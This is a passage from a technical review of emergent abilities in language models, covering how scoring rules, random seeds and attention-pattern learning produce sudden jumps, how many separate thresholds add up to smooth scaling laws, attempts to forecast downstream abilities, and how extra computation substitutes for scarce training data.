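Schaeffer and colleagues tested this account on GPT-3 models. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the jumps in four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication disappeared. When they scored whole answers but used many more test questions, even the smallest models were above chance. Over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests of language models, appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules, exact match and multiple-choice grade. They also induced a jump in small image networks by counting an image as reconstructed only if its error fell below a cut-off.

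If this explanation is right for a task, there is no threshold for hard-phase theory to explain. But Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that some abilities might genuinely appear abruptly. Wei and colleagues had already found that the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved even among small models whose scores were close to random. They still considered the scoring rule at best an incomplete explanation, partly because jumps also occur on classification tasks, where the answer has only one part.

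Later work found jumps that remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese. Even the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, a continuous measure, started to rise only after the model's loss during pre-training (the initial training on a large body of text) fell below a certain level. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all. Researchers have also seen sharp transitions in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal representations.

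A jump that remains when the metric changes can still have a simple cause. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer cannot solve without a minimum number of layers. A shallower network cannot represent the solution, however much data it is trained on. Performance therefore jumps sharply with model size under any reasonable metric, but a hard phase is not the cause.

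### Success and failure across random seeds

Most scaling curves plot only one trained model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained many models at each size, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. On several tasks, the models split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed, with few in between.

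In one task, models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. With 200 seeds per model size, the most common outcome jumped from failure to success at a certain size, but the average accuracy and the share of successful runs rose much more gradually. In a counting task, one seed gave a nearly straight scaling curve and another gave a sudden breakthrough with the same data and settings.

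Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous score, the loss on the worst token in each answer. The two groups remained, so the scoring rule didn't cause this split.

The group of successful runs did appear abruptly, once the models had three layers or two attention heads (attention operations that run side by side) per layer. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity for the task. Success became the most common outcome only at a larger size. A single run at each size would therefore put the threshold too high and confuse what the network can represent with how reliably training finds a solution.

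They found a similar split in pre-trained language models. They took the Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture.

| Model | Share of MMLU in the training data | Result across 80 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 5% | most runs near 0% accuracy |
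| 0.5 billion parameters | 10% | one group near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| 0.5 billion parameters | more than 20% | all runs around 25% or more |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 10% | all runs around 25% or more |

Guessing among four options gives 25 per cent accuracy, so the group near zero had not learned to answer with one of the options. The split was mostly between models that had learned the answer format and models that had not, and the format is a minor skill. Still, a larger model needed less of the relevant data, as Edelman and colleagues found for parities.

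The resemblance to hard phases is weaker for the other tasks, because the training data may not determine the right answer. A model can fit sums of up to 35 digits perfectly with a rule that fails at 40 digits. A similar problem arises in a grammar task where models learned to turn statements into questions. Every question in the training data fitted both the correct rule of English and a simpler wrong one, and the other sentences gave only indirect evidence of which was right. With six layers, most runs learned the correct rule and scored 100 per cent on the test, while some learned the wrong one and scored zero. Success then depends on which of two good fits training reaches, whereas in a hard phase only one solution fits well and training fails to find it.

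### Sudden learning of attention patterns in Pythia

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined what happens inside language models when a skill appears. They used Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each size. Pythia includes saved copies of each model, called checkpoints, from throughout training. Training lasts 143,000 updates, and after the earliest part the checkpoints are 1,000 updates apart.

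One test prompt was a string of numbers followed by the same string without its last number, which the model had to supply. The other prompts tested whether the model could repeat a word it had seen, continue a numbered list, or work out which of two people in a sentence received something. A skill counted as learned if the model's top prediction was right at the end of training.

All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned to copy the string, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though models of the same size learned it at very different points in training. In the runs that learned it, the probability of the right answer stayed very small and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. Because this probability is a continuous measure, exact-match scoring can't be the cause of the jump.

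An attention pattern is the set of weights that determine how much each token draws on every earlier token. To copy a string, a model needs one head that attends to the previous token and another that attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. Baherwani and colleagues found that such heads spread their attention almost evenly before the jump and had these specific patterns just after it.

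One experiment tested whether the attention patterns caused the jump. It ran the prompt through the last checkpoint before the jump, forcing one head at a time to use its attention pattern from the next checkpoint. It then ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the right answer. Copying the patterns of the top 16 heads together, with the older model's weights unchanged, raised that probability most of the way to the newer model's level. Copying fewer heads had less effect, so the skill depends on several heads working together.

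This is good evidence that the earlier model lacked only the ability to attend to the right tokens and already had the other parts it needed. Sixteen heads are a small fraction of the 384 in the largest of these models, but two-thirds of the 24 in the smallest. The copied patterns also came from the same prompt, so on a copying task they point almost directly to the answer.

Baherwani and colleagues mostly measured one prompt per skill, because different prompts for the same skill had jumps at different times. A benchmark that averages over many prompts would therefore show a more gradual rise. In the 410-million-parameter models, the top heads for different copying prompts overlapped by about 23 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for random heads.

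Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, found the same bottleneck in small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks. Attention patterns improved during the plateau, well before the loss dropped, and changing the attention directly made the plateau longer or shorter. The models tended to repeat the same output during the plateau, and so did the openly documented language models Pythia and OLMo early in their training.

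Abrupt learning can also occur while the overall loss falls smoothly. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, grouped training examples by when and how their losses changed. Some groups improved in sudden steps, and many of those groups corresponded to recognisable concepts.

### A sparse parity inside a transformer

Nobody knows the correct attention pattern for ordinary text, so Baherwani and colleagues also built a task where they did know it. Each sequence has 16 random bits followed by 16 bits that the model must predict. Each of these is the parity of three of the random bits, at positions that stay fixed throughout training. The model must therefore learn sixteen sparse parities at once, from noise-free labels.

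A one-layer transformer with eight heads learned this in steps. Each drop in the loss came from learning the three relevant cells for one output bit. In the most closely examined drop, two heads went from attending almost evenly across the cells to attending to the correct ones within 500 updates.

They then varied the number of cells and how many of them affected each output. Patterns in which about half the cells mattered were the hardest to learn. With 32 cells, the model learned almost nothing in 10,000 updates unless each output depended on a single cell or on all of them.

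| Cells | Relevant cells per output | Possible sets of relevant cells | Transformer after 10,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 70 | learned |
| 16 | 3 | 560 | learned |
| 16 | 8 | 12,870 | almost no progress |
| 32 | 3 | 4,960 | no progress |
| 32 | 16 | about 601 million | no progress |

The way difficulty varies with the number of relevant cells looks like a computational barrier. For a given total number of cells, the number of possible sets of relevant cells is largest when half the cells matter and falls to one when all of them do, and difficulty follows the same pattern. More heads also helped, presumably because each head searches for patterns separately. A model with 128 heads of the smallest possible size still learned the 16-cell task with three relevant cells.

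A second task had a much simpler pattern. The model had to predict the next row of cells, where each cell depended on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. The plateau still lengthened as the rows got longer, and with 512 cells per row the model made no progress in 10,000 updates.

Zucchet, d'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, studied an even simpler case, a linear regression in which only one token in the sequence matters. Learning still plateaus, even though the task involves no parity. If attention starts out even over 512 tokens, the relevant one contributes only 1/512 of the average that the model uses for its prediction. The model learns slowly from such a weak signal, and training does little to shift attention to the right token until the model has learned what to do with it. Repeating the relevant information, within a sequence or across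 the dataset, strengthens the signal and helps the model learn.

### Why this threshold belongs to the transformer

These tasks are easy for other algorithms. With 32 cells and three relevant ones, a short program can test all 4,960 possible sets for each output bit. After 25 examples, the chance that any wrong set still fits is about 0.015 per cent. Even a method that relies on averages should need only thousands of examples, ignoring constants. The transformer was trained on at least 10,000 and made no progress. The task is therefore in the easy phase, and the network threshold is well above the computational one, as it was for the single neuron on phase retrieval.

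Results from another neural network, the MLP-Mixer, confirm this. It replaces attention with a learned table of weights for how much each position contributes to every other position. On the hardest 16-cell patterns, it reached a much lower loss than the transformer, and Baherwani and colleagues describe it as an order of magnitude better at learning the pattern. With 32 cells, three of them relevant, it made reasonable progress, while the transformer and five other architectures stayed at their starting loss. By contrast, the wide networks stuck at the universal solution probably faced a barrier in the problem itself, since changing the algorithm didn't help them.

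The MLP-Mixer did worse than the transformer on the task with neighbouring cells, probably because it has to learn the same local pattern separately at every position. This means it isn't a better learner in general. Each architecture makes some patterns easy to find and others hard, so the threshold for a skill depends on how well the architecture suits the skill's pattern.

Baherwani and colleagues also gave the transformer a hint by raising its attention scores for the correct cells. The plateau disappeared on both tasks. With 16 cells, eight of them relevant, the transformer converged in under 1,000 updates with the hint and made almost no progress in 10,000 without it. This shows that finding the pattern is the bottleneck and that the rest of the task is easy.

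For the parities, the hint lists the relevant cells, which is the solution itself. The task becoming easy with the hint therefore doesn't tell us whether the threshold comes from the task or from the network. Decryption is also easy with the secret key, yet it is in a hard phase without it. The hint is more informative for the neighbouring cells, where it reveals only that nearby cells matter. Convolutional networks have that assumption built in, so they would have little to search for.

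Even in this small setting, only some ways of making a transformer larger help it find the pattern sooner. On the parity task, a one-layer model learned the pattern reliably, but models with eight or twelve layers failed to learn it in 10,000 updates. More layers did help on the task with neighbouring cells and many possible rules.

The skills in the Pythia experiments are also easy for simple algorithms. A few lines of code can copy a repeated string, and a learner that considered copying as a possible rule could confirm it from a handful of examples. These transformers needed thousands of updates because they had to assemble the rule from attention patterns that are nearly useless until several are in place. This barrier affects anyone training a transformer, but a different architecture or training recipe can lower it. In a small trial with four seeds, Baherwani and colleagues trained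 models briefly on artificial sequences before ordinary text, and the models tended to learn to repeat earlier words sooner. This training didn't consistently help them continue numbered lists.

All of this evidence comes from elementary skills in models with fewer than a billion parameters. Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether more complex abilities in larger models depend on attention patterns in the same way. For most of those abilities, nobody has trained models from enough random seeds or saved enough checkpoints to distinguish a failed search during training from too few layers or a change in the answer format.

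## If each skill has its own threshold, why do scaling laws look smooth, and can jumps be forecast?

A scaling law can look smooth even if the model learns every skill abruptly, because the total loss combines many drops that happen at different amounts of data. The model learns strong or common skills first, and these cause large drops. Later skills cause drops too small to see individually, so the curve looks smooth. The total loss is therefore fairly easy to forecast, but it is still hard to predict when the model will learn any one skill.

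In the toy models that behave this way, even an ideal learner with unlimited computing power learns in jumps, so a jump alone isn't evidence of a statistical-computational gap. A gap changes the whole scaling curve, either shifting it towards more data or making it fall more slowly.

### How separate jumps add up to a power law

Suppose the target is a sum of many features, each with its own hidden direction, and feature p has strength p^(−2β/2) = p^(−β). Until the learner finds it, feature p adds its squared strength, p^(−2β), to the loss. The rest of the target acts as noise that hides a weak feature, so the number of examples needed to find a feature is inversely proportional to its squared strength. The learner therefore finds feature p once the sample ratio n/d reaches about p^(2β).

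The learner therefore finds about P = (n/d)^(1/(2β)) features at a given sample ratio n/d. The remaining loss is the sum of the squared strengths of the features not yet learned, which is roughly proportional to P^(1−2β) when β is above 1/2. Substituting for P gives a loss that falls as a power law, (n/d)^(1/(2β) − 1).

With β = 1, the strengths are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and the loss falls as one over the square root of the sample ratio.

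| Sample ratio | Features learned | Remaining loss | Drop in loss from the latest feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.64 | 61% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.095 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.010 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |

The model learns the hundredth feature at a ratio of 10,000 and the next at 10,201. By then the steps are 2 per cent apart in data and each lowers the loss by 1 per cent, so in most experiments they would be hard to distinguish from a smooth curve.

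The loss looks smooth only if the features differ widely in strength. If they were all equally strong, the learner would find them at about the same sample ratio and the loss would have one large drop, as in the wide networks with equal output weights.

### Skills that differ in how often they help

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, applied this idea to language models, where skills differ in how often they are useful. They suppose that a model's knowledge consists of separate units, each of which it either has or lacks, and that the k-th most useful unit helps on a fraction of the text proportional to k^(−(α+1)). If learning a unit takes a fixed number of examples that use it, the loss falls as the total number of training examples to the power −α/(α+1). Frequency plays the role that squared strength has in the feature calculation, and setting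 α + 1 equal to 2β gives the same exponent. If model size is the limit instead, and every unit takes up the same number of parameters, the loss falls as the number of parameters to the power −α.

They tested this on 500 sparse parities, each depending on three of 100 bits, with extra inputs that indicated which parity to compute. Some parities appeared far more often than others, following a power law. Networks with one hidden layer learned each parity abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly.

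The evidence from language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. Over the six smallest models they tested, the average loss fell as the number of parameters to the power −0.083, so a model ten times larger had about 17 per cent lower loss. On some tokens, the loss dropped at one particular model size, as the hypothesis predicts when a token depends on a single skill. On most tokens, it improved at several sizes. They interpret this as the effect of several skills that each help a little, but acknowledge that it might be simpler to treat the improvement as gradual. They had only one training run per size, so chance could explain some of the sharp drops.

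They then tried to measure the frequencies directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped those with similar gradients, on the assumption that tokens relying on the same skill would change the same weights. If the hypothesis holds, group sizes should fall off as a power law with an exponent of about −1.08. They measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, which is consistent with the prediction but also with many other exponents.

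*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model predicts the effect of network size well but usually underestimates how fast the loss falls over training. It also notes that if frequencies fall exactly as 1/k, the model predicts no power-law improvement with size, which contradicts what researchers observe.

Even so, the sudden steps that Kangaslahti and colleagues found beneath a language model's smooth loss curve are independent evidence for the general idea.

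### The same pattern under gradient descent

The simple calculation assumes that the learner finds each feature separately, but this isn't guaranteed in a real network, where neurons can compete for the same feature. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, proved that a two-layer network trained with one-pass stochastic gradient descent does find features separately when the target is a sum of neurons with perpendicular directions. The target neurons' activation must be even and have an information exponent above 2, like the fourth Hermite polynomial.

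For one neuron learning the fourth Hermite polynomial, the squared overlap with the hidden direction at time t is approximately its starting value divided by 1 − t/T. The learning time T is inversely proportional to the feature's strength and to the starting value, so a feature half as strong takes twice as long to learn. With d = 1,000, the squared overlap starts at about 0.001 and reaches 0.002 halfway to T, 0.01 at 90 per cent of T and 0.1 at 99 per cent, so nearly all the visible progress comes at the end.

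The network starts with tiny weights, so the neurons barely affect each other's gradients and the features hardly interfere with each other. Once a neuron has learned a feature, that feature no longer contributes to the loss, and the other neurons move towards the remaining features. A network with m neurons can learn about m features, ignoring logarithmic factors, so its loss eventually levels off at a value proportional to m^(1−2β). In a simulation with 1,024 features, β = 0.8 and 2,048 inputs, the steps merged into a smooth curve. The loss of the best network for a given computing budget fell at roughly the predicted rate.

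The slope also depends on the learning rate. With β = 1 and a fixed rate, the loss falls as one over the number of steps. If the experimenter chooses the best rate for each number of steps, the loss falls as one over the square root of that number, which matches the simple calculation. The fixed rate gives a steeper curve only because it has to be small enough for the weakest feature, so the strong features take longer to learn than necessary.

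One-pass training still needs far more data than the best efficient methods, even for the strongest feature. This inefficiency doesn't change the slope of the scaling law, because it multiplies the data needed for every feature by the same factor.

### An ideal learner also learns in jumps

In *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, Nguyen and Barbier (2026) showed that, in their model, even the best possible learner with unlimited computing power learns in jumps, so the jumps don't occur only because gradient descent is a limited algorithm. The target is a wide one-layer network with Gaussian inputs and output weights that fall as a power law across neurons. Its activation, like tanh, has no quadratic part.

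In their calculation, the ideal learner recovers a neuron only if its signal-to-noise ratio is above a fixed threshold. This is the sample ratio multiplied by the square of the neuron's output weight, divided by the sum of the label noise and the learner's current error. As the dataset grows, neurons cross the threshold one at a time. Each time, the learner's overlap with that neuron jumps from zero to a substantial value and the error drops. No learner can smooth out these steps, because below the threshold the data contain too little information to recover the neuron's direction. The overlaps jump because the activation has no quadratic part. With other activations, individual features can emerge gradually.

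Nguyen and Barbier call the number of recoverable neurons the effective width. For a target with 100 neurons, 200 inputs and β = 1, ignoring constants, about 20 neurons are recoverable with 80,000 examples and all 100 with two million. Until all the neurons are recoverable, the error falls as one over the square root of the number of examples. After that, more data only sharpen the estimates, and the error falls as one over the number of examples.

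Their derivation uses methods from statistical physics and isn't a proof. Simulations matched the predicted errors and overlaps, but Nguyen and Barbier started them with the recoverable neurons already in place. The simulations therefore confirm the predicted error once the learner has found those neurons, but don't test how many it could find.

They also trained ordinary networks with Adam on a target of this size. With 40,000 examples, a network narrower than the target did better than one as wide as the target, because the wider network's extra neurons fitted noise. When the network's width was close to the effective width, the error fell at the predicted rates in both regimes as the amount of data grew.

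The main exception was that Adam never learned about 5 per cent of the weakest neurons, so the error fell more slowly than predicted at the largest data sizes. A statistical-computational gap could explain this, but so could the number of training passes, the learning rate or the way the procedure rescaled the weights, and we can't tell from the experiments which explanation is right. Nguyen and Barbier do expect some gap. For one activation, the third Hermite polynomial, finding a single neuron in heavy noise is equivalent to finding a hidden direction in a noisy three-way array of numbers, a task with a known gap.

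### Where a gap would show

If an algorithm needs the same multiple of the ideal amount of data for every feature, its loss curve keeps its slope and shifts towards more data. Suppose that β = 1 and the multiple is 12, the factor by which a single neuron trailed AMP on phase retrieval. The network's loss would then be about 3.5 times the ideal at every dataset size. The two curves would be parallel lines on logarithmic axes, so someone who saw only the network's results would have no reason to suspect a gap.

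The slope changes if the penalty is larger for weaker features. *Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models* (Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the targets are sums of even functions of hidden directions, with strengths that fall as a power law.

Whether efficient methods can match the ideal learner's rate depends on the noise sensitivity exponent s, which sets how badly heavy label noise hurts AMP. When s = 1, which covers most ordinary even functions, the best efficient methods learn feature p at a sample ratio proportional to p^(2β), the same rate as the ideal learner. A simple spectral method achieves this without knowing the form of the target. Defilippis and colleagues proved that a two-layer network can then learn the whole function at the same rate when it is trained in two stages, with the spectral method setting the first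 layer.

With s = 2, as for the fourth Hermite polynomial, AMP learns feature p only at a ratio proportional to p^(4β). This is because the unlearned features and the label noise act as heavy noise around a weak feature, and AMP then needs data proportional to 1/SNR^s, where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. The table shows the results for β = 1, leaving out constants.

| Sample ratio | Features learned, ideal learner | Loss, ideal learner | Features learned, AMP | Loss, AMP |
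|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 32 | 0.03 |

Halving the loss takes four times as much data for the ideal learner and sixteen times as much for AMP. Both learn their features one at a time, so the staircase appears with or without a gap, and the gap only spreads the steps further apart. Defilippis and colleagues proved the results in the AMP column. The columns for the ideal learner are a conjecture when s = 2, because Defilippis and colleagues expect, but haven't proved, that the noise sensitivity exponent leaves the statistical thresholds unchanged.

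This is consistent with Ren and colleagues' finding of the faster rate for the same polynomial. AMP is limited to a number of examples proportional to d, which is too few to detect the fourth-order signal directly. It relies instead on transformed labels, which make a weak feature look even weaker. One-pass training uses far more data and detects the signal directly.

A slow scaling law could therefore be a sign of a gap, but the slope alone can't establish one. A target with β = 1 and s = 2 gives AMP a loss that falls as the sample ratio to the power −1/4. A target with β = 2/3 and s = 1 gives the same slope with no gap in the rate, because it has more weak features that matter. To tell them apart, a researcher would need an independent measurement of feature strength, which nobody has for natural text.

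### What the theory says about forecasts

The total loss is the easiest quantity to forecast. Each new feature accounts for a shrinking share of it, so mispredicting when any one feature is learned hardly affects the forecast. The forecast still assumes that the strengths of the remaining features keep following the same power law and that the training recipe stays the same.

Forecasting the order in which a network learns skills requires knowing their strengths. Even then, random initialization can change the order of skills with similar strengths. In Ren and colleagues' model, the time to learn a feature depends on its strength multiplied by its squared overlap with the neuron that starts closest to it. If that squared overlap is twice as large for one feature as for another, the first feature is learned earlier unless the second is at least twice as strong.

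Michaud and colleagues suggest estimating how often a skill would help a language model predict its training text. If a model needed 1,000 examples to learn a skill that helps on one token in ten million, it would need to train on about ten billion tokens. But the number of examples a skill requires can vary enormously, as it did for the attention patterns that Baherwani and colleagues studied. The calculation also doesn't account for the possibility that some skills depend on others.

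The arrival of a particular skill is the hardest to predict, because small errors in its estimated strength become large errors in the amount of data needed. The threshold is proportional to one over the squared strength, so a twofold error in the strength makes the predicted threshold wrong by a factor of four. If s = 2, the same error makes AMP's predicted threshold wrong by a factor of sixteen.

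In principle, measurements inside the network could predict a jump long before the loss moves. In Ren and colleagues' formula, the reciprocal of the squared overlap falls linearly over training and reaches zero at the learning time T, so someone who measured the overlap early could extend the line to estimate T. But measuring the overlap requires knowing the hidden direction, which nobody knows for a skill that no model has yet learned. Close to the threshold, the random seed also affects whether a run succeeds, so, as Zhao and colleagues argue, a forecast has to include the probability of success.

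### Attempts to predict language models' abilities

Researchers can forecast a language model's total loss, but doing so requires careful experiments. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. The result depended mainly on how thoroughly they tuned settings such as the learning rate. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, no scaling law was visible. With 64, a law appeared but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it extrapolated accurately. Small models are much more sensitive to these settings than large ones, so a researcher who tunes too little might see irregular scaling unrelated to thresholds. Lourie and colleagues warn that even with good tuning, small errors compound in extrapolation.

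Individual abilities are less predictable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie et al., 2025) re-examined data from earlier studies and found that most tasks had no predictable scaling law, with as few as 39 per cent scaling reliably. Some scores rose and then fell, some had no trend, and some jumped.

Forecasts are more accurate in more controlled experiments. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), a team at Apple used one recipe to train a large set of models with up to 17 billion parameters, then fitted a power law to the logarithm of their accuracy on twelve benchmarks. The law predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times more computation than those used for the fit, to within about 2 percentage points on average. The error was 0.5 points on SciQ, a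 science quiz, and 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

The fit used only models that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. The method can therefore predict how an ability will improve after it appears, but not when it will first appear. A uniform training recipe also made forecasting easier for Krajewski and colleagues. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that mixed training pipelines, noisy metrics and emergent abilities often break scaling trends in realistic settings, and that post-training can greatly change a model's scores.

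A benchmark's average is also easier to forecast than its parts. Krajewski and colleagues note that GPT-4's developers extrapolated its score on a set of programming problems from models trained with a thousandth of the computation, although results on individual problems could get worse as models grew. We would expect this from a sum of thresholds if the problems need many different skills.

Another approach is to forecast a model's loss and then predict its abilities from those of existing models with the same loss. Lourie and colleagues cite evidence that models trained on the same data have the same abilities whenever they have the same loss, whatever their size or architecture. But if an ability appears only below a certain loss, as some results on multiple-choice exams suggest, this method can't predict it until a model has reached that loss.

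Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, looked for signs of progress that appear before a model can solve a task. Because a model may be able to follow a solution it can't produce, they gave the model a worked solution and measured how well it predicted each next token, for example by how often the right token was among its top five guesses.

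They used the first 80,000 training steps of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to predict its accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests after 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as many. The new measure's typical error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts based on the loss and 5.5 for forecasts based on computation. It was most accurate on only five of the ten tests, but it avoided the largest errors. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, it was off by 0.3 points, while the loss-based forecast was off by 9.4.

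The same idea works for choosing training data. Patel and colleagues used models of 4 million parameters to compare 25 collections of text. They correctly predicted which collection would produce the better billion-parameter model for more than 85 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Predicting which of two collections is better is easier than predicting when a model will gain a particular skill. The 18-fold forecasts cover only one training run of one model. Patel and colleagues also didn't try to forecast accuracy on hard reasoning tests, where small models and early checkpoints often score about the same.

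## Would a gap cost a large training run anything?

A statistical-computational gap matters to a large training run only if the run is short of data. A run with plenty of text and limited computing power loses little, because closing a gap takes far more computation than training on more text. If good data are scarce, the gap determines how much extra computation can make up for the shortage. In recent experiments on small datasets, extra computation replaced a lot of data, which suggests that ordinary training recipes waste data and stop well short of any computational limit.

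### When the data run out

The amount of text used in a large training run depends mainly on the computing budget. According to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, and the Chinchilla rule, a common guideline from 2022, recommends about 20 tokens per parameter. By those figures, 10²⁶ operations would train a model with about 900 billion parameters on about 18 trillion tokens.

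Suppose that 1,000 examples of some skill are enough in principle, but the best efficient method needs a million. The target z² · exp(−z²) has a gap of this size at d = 1,000. Whether the gap matters depends on how often the skill appears in the training text.

| The skill comes up once in | Text needed in principle | Text needed by the efficient method |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million tokens | 10 billion tokens | 10 trillion tokens |
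| 1 billion tokens | 1 trillion tokens | 1,000 trillion tokens |

A run that reads 18 trillion tokens learns the more common skill a little over halfway through, so the gap only delays that skill. The same run never learns the rarer skill, although it reads 18 times as much text as the skill requires in principle. The developer could train on about 55 times more text, if that much exists. If it doesn't, only a method that needs fewer examples will help.

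On this target, such a method takes about 10³⁰ steps to cut the examples from a million to 100,000, which is ten thousand times the computation of the whole run. Saving data takes much less computation if the waste comes from the training recipe. On the third Hermite polynomial, a network that reuses the same few thousand examples many times can match one trained on a million fresh examples.

The amount of computation needed to replace data therefore suggests how close a network is to the computational threshold. If a modest amount of extra computation replaces a lot of data, the network was well above the threshold, but if the amount needed becomes enormous, the network may have reached it.

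### Fixed text, growing computation

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) is an open competition that measures how much language models improve with more computation when the training data is fixed. Everyone trains on the same 100 million tokens of web text, and the lowest loss on unseen text wins. Separate tracks set different limits on computing time, and one has almost no limit. The starting entry, a transformer with 2.7 billion parameters, reached a loss of 3.402 after training for 47 minutes on one machine with eight H100 graphics processors. The run cost about $12.

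The table shows the best result in each track in late April 2026. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

| Computing time | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes on one machine | 3.332 | 28.0 |
| 1 hour on one machine | 3.195 | 24.4 |
| 2 hours on one machine | 3.150 | 23.3 |
| 68 hours on four machines | 3.001 | 20.1 |

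More computation helped at every level, but with diminishing returns. Each doubling lowered the loss by about 0.07 between 15 minutes and an hour, by 0.045 between one hour and two, and by about 0.02 after that. The gains had not levelled off, and the two-hour record fell again in early May, to 3.144. The comparison is rough because different people tuned the entries. For example, the longest run's listed changes don't include a weight-decay schedule that had just lowered the loss in the one-hour and two-hour tracks.

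Better methods mattered as much as extra computation. The one-hour record fell from 3.402 to 3.195 in two months with hardly any more computing time, and that drop was about half the improvement in the unlimited track over the same period.

In March, Q Labs reported that ten models of 1.8 billion parameters each, trained on the 100 million tokens, matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens. A ten-model entry from the week before used about 50 times the computing time of the starting entry. If that entry is the same system, about 50 times the computation made up for having a tenth of the data. In the toy problem with a true gap, the same reduction in data requires about 10³⁰ steps. The networks in the Slowrun were therefore probably nowhere near a computational threshold, at least for most of what they learned.

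### What the extra computation does

The competitors spent most of the extra computation on larger models, more passes over the text and ensembles, which average the predictions of several models. Large models tend to memorise a small dataset, so they need unusually strong weight decay. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did better than one with 2.7 billion without suitable regularisation, but larger models did better again with strong weight decay. In the unlimited track, training each new model to match both the text and the previous model's predictions lowered the loss from 3.166 to 3.126.

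*Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* (Vegesna, Baron et al., 2026) fits a scaling law for training on fixed data. The loss is the sum of a constant floor, a term that shrinks as the model grows, a term that shrinks as the model reads more tokens (including repeats), and an overfitting term that grows with repetition and model size. Ensembling M models subtracts an amount proportional to (1 − 1/M)^μ, where μ is a fitted exponent.

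With μ = 1, the ensemble term has the same form as the rule Barbier and colleagues found for averaging wide networks stuck at the universal solution. Averaging removes the errors that differ between models and leaves those they share.

The constant floor in the scaling law includes the real unpredictability of language and any pattern that no model of this kind can find. If part of the text were in a hard phase, the resulting extra loss would be hidden in the floor.

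Vegesna and colleagues found that loss on fixed data keeps falling with more computation if the settings are scaled correctly, whereas earlier recipes get worse. They also extrapolated their law to 5 trillion tokens. For that much text, the Chinchilla rule gives a model with 250 billion parameters, which takes about 7.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train. With 10²⁹ operations, the best choice under their law is an ensemble with about 7,000 times as many parameters in total. That amount of computation is a thousand times the upper limit McCandlish gave for most of the 2026 Claude models. The settings stayed near-optimal at 16 times the computation used for the fit, but this extrapolation goes much further.

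Their motivation is that people learn language from about 200 million tokens, which they estimate makes people about a million times more sample-efficient than AI. A brain can only do a limited amount of computation, so if the comparison is fair, ordinary language skills aren't in a hard phase at that amount of data. But children also see and touch the things people talk about, and they inherit a brain shaped by evolution, so their senses and evolution may supply some of the missing data.

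### Fields where data are scarce

Data is often even scarcer outside language. *Towards Universal Data-Efficient Pretraining* (Satheesh, Mandal et al., 2026) notes that a large public benchmark for molecules has between 1,500 and 450,000 labelled examples per task after decades of laboratory work. Just over two million crystal structures are publicly available, and simulating one can take hours on a supercomputer. In these fields, there may never be enough data for a method that needs ten times more than necessary.

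Satheesh and colleagues used one recipe for repeated training on all three of their data types, without redesigning it for each.

| Data | Unique data the standard recipe would need to match one run |
|---|---|
| Molecules | up to 56 times as much |
| DNA of plants, animals and other eukaryotes | up to 24 times as much |
| Crystal structures | up to 24 times as much |

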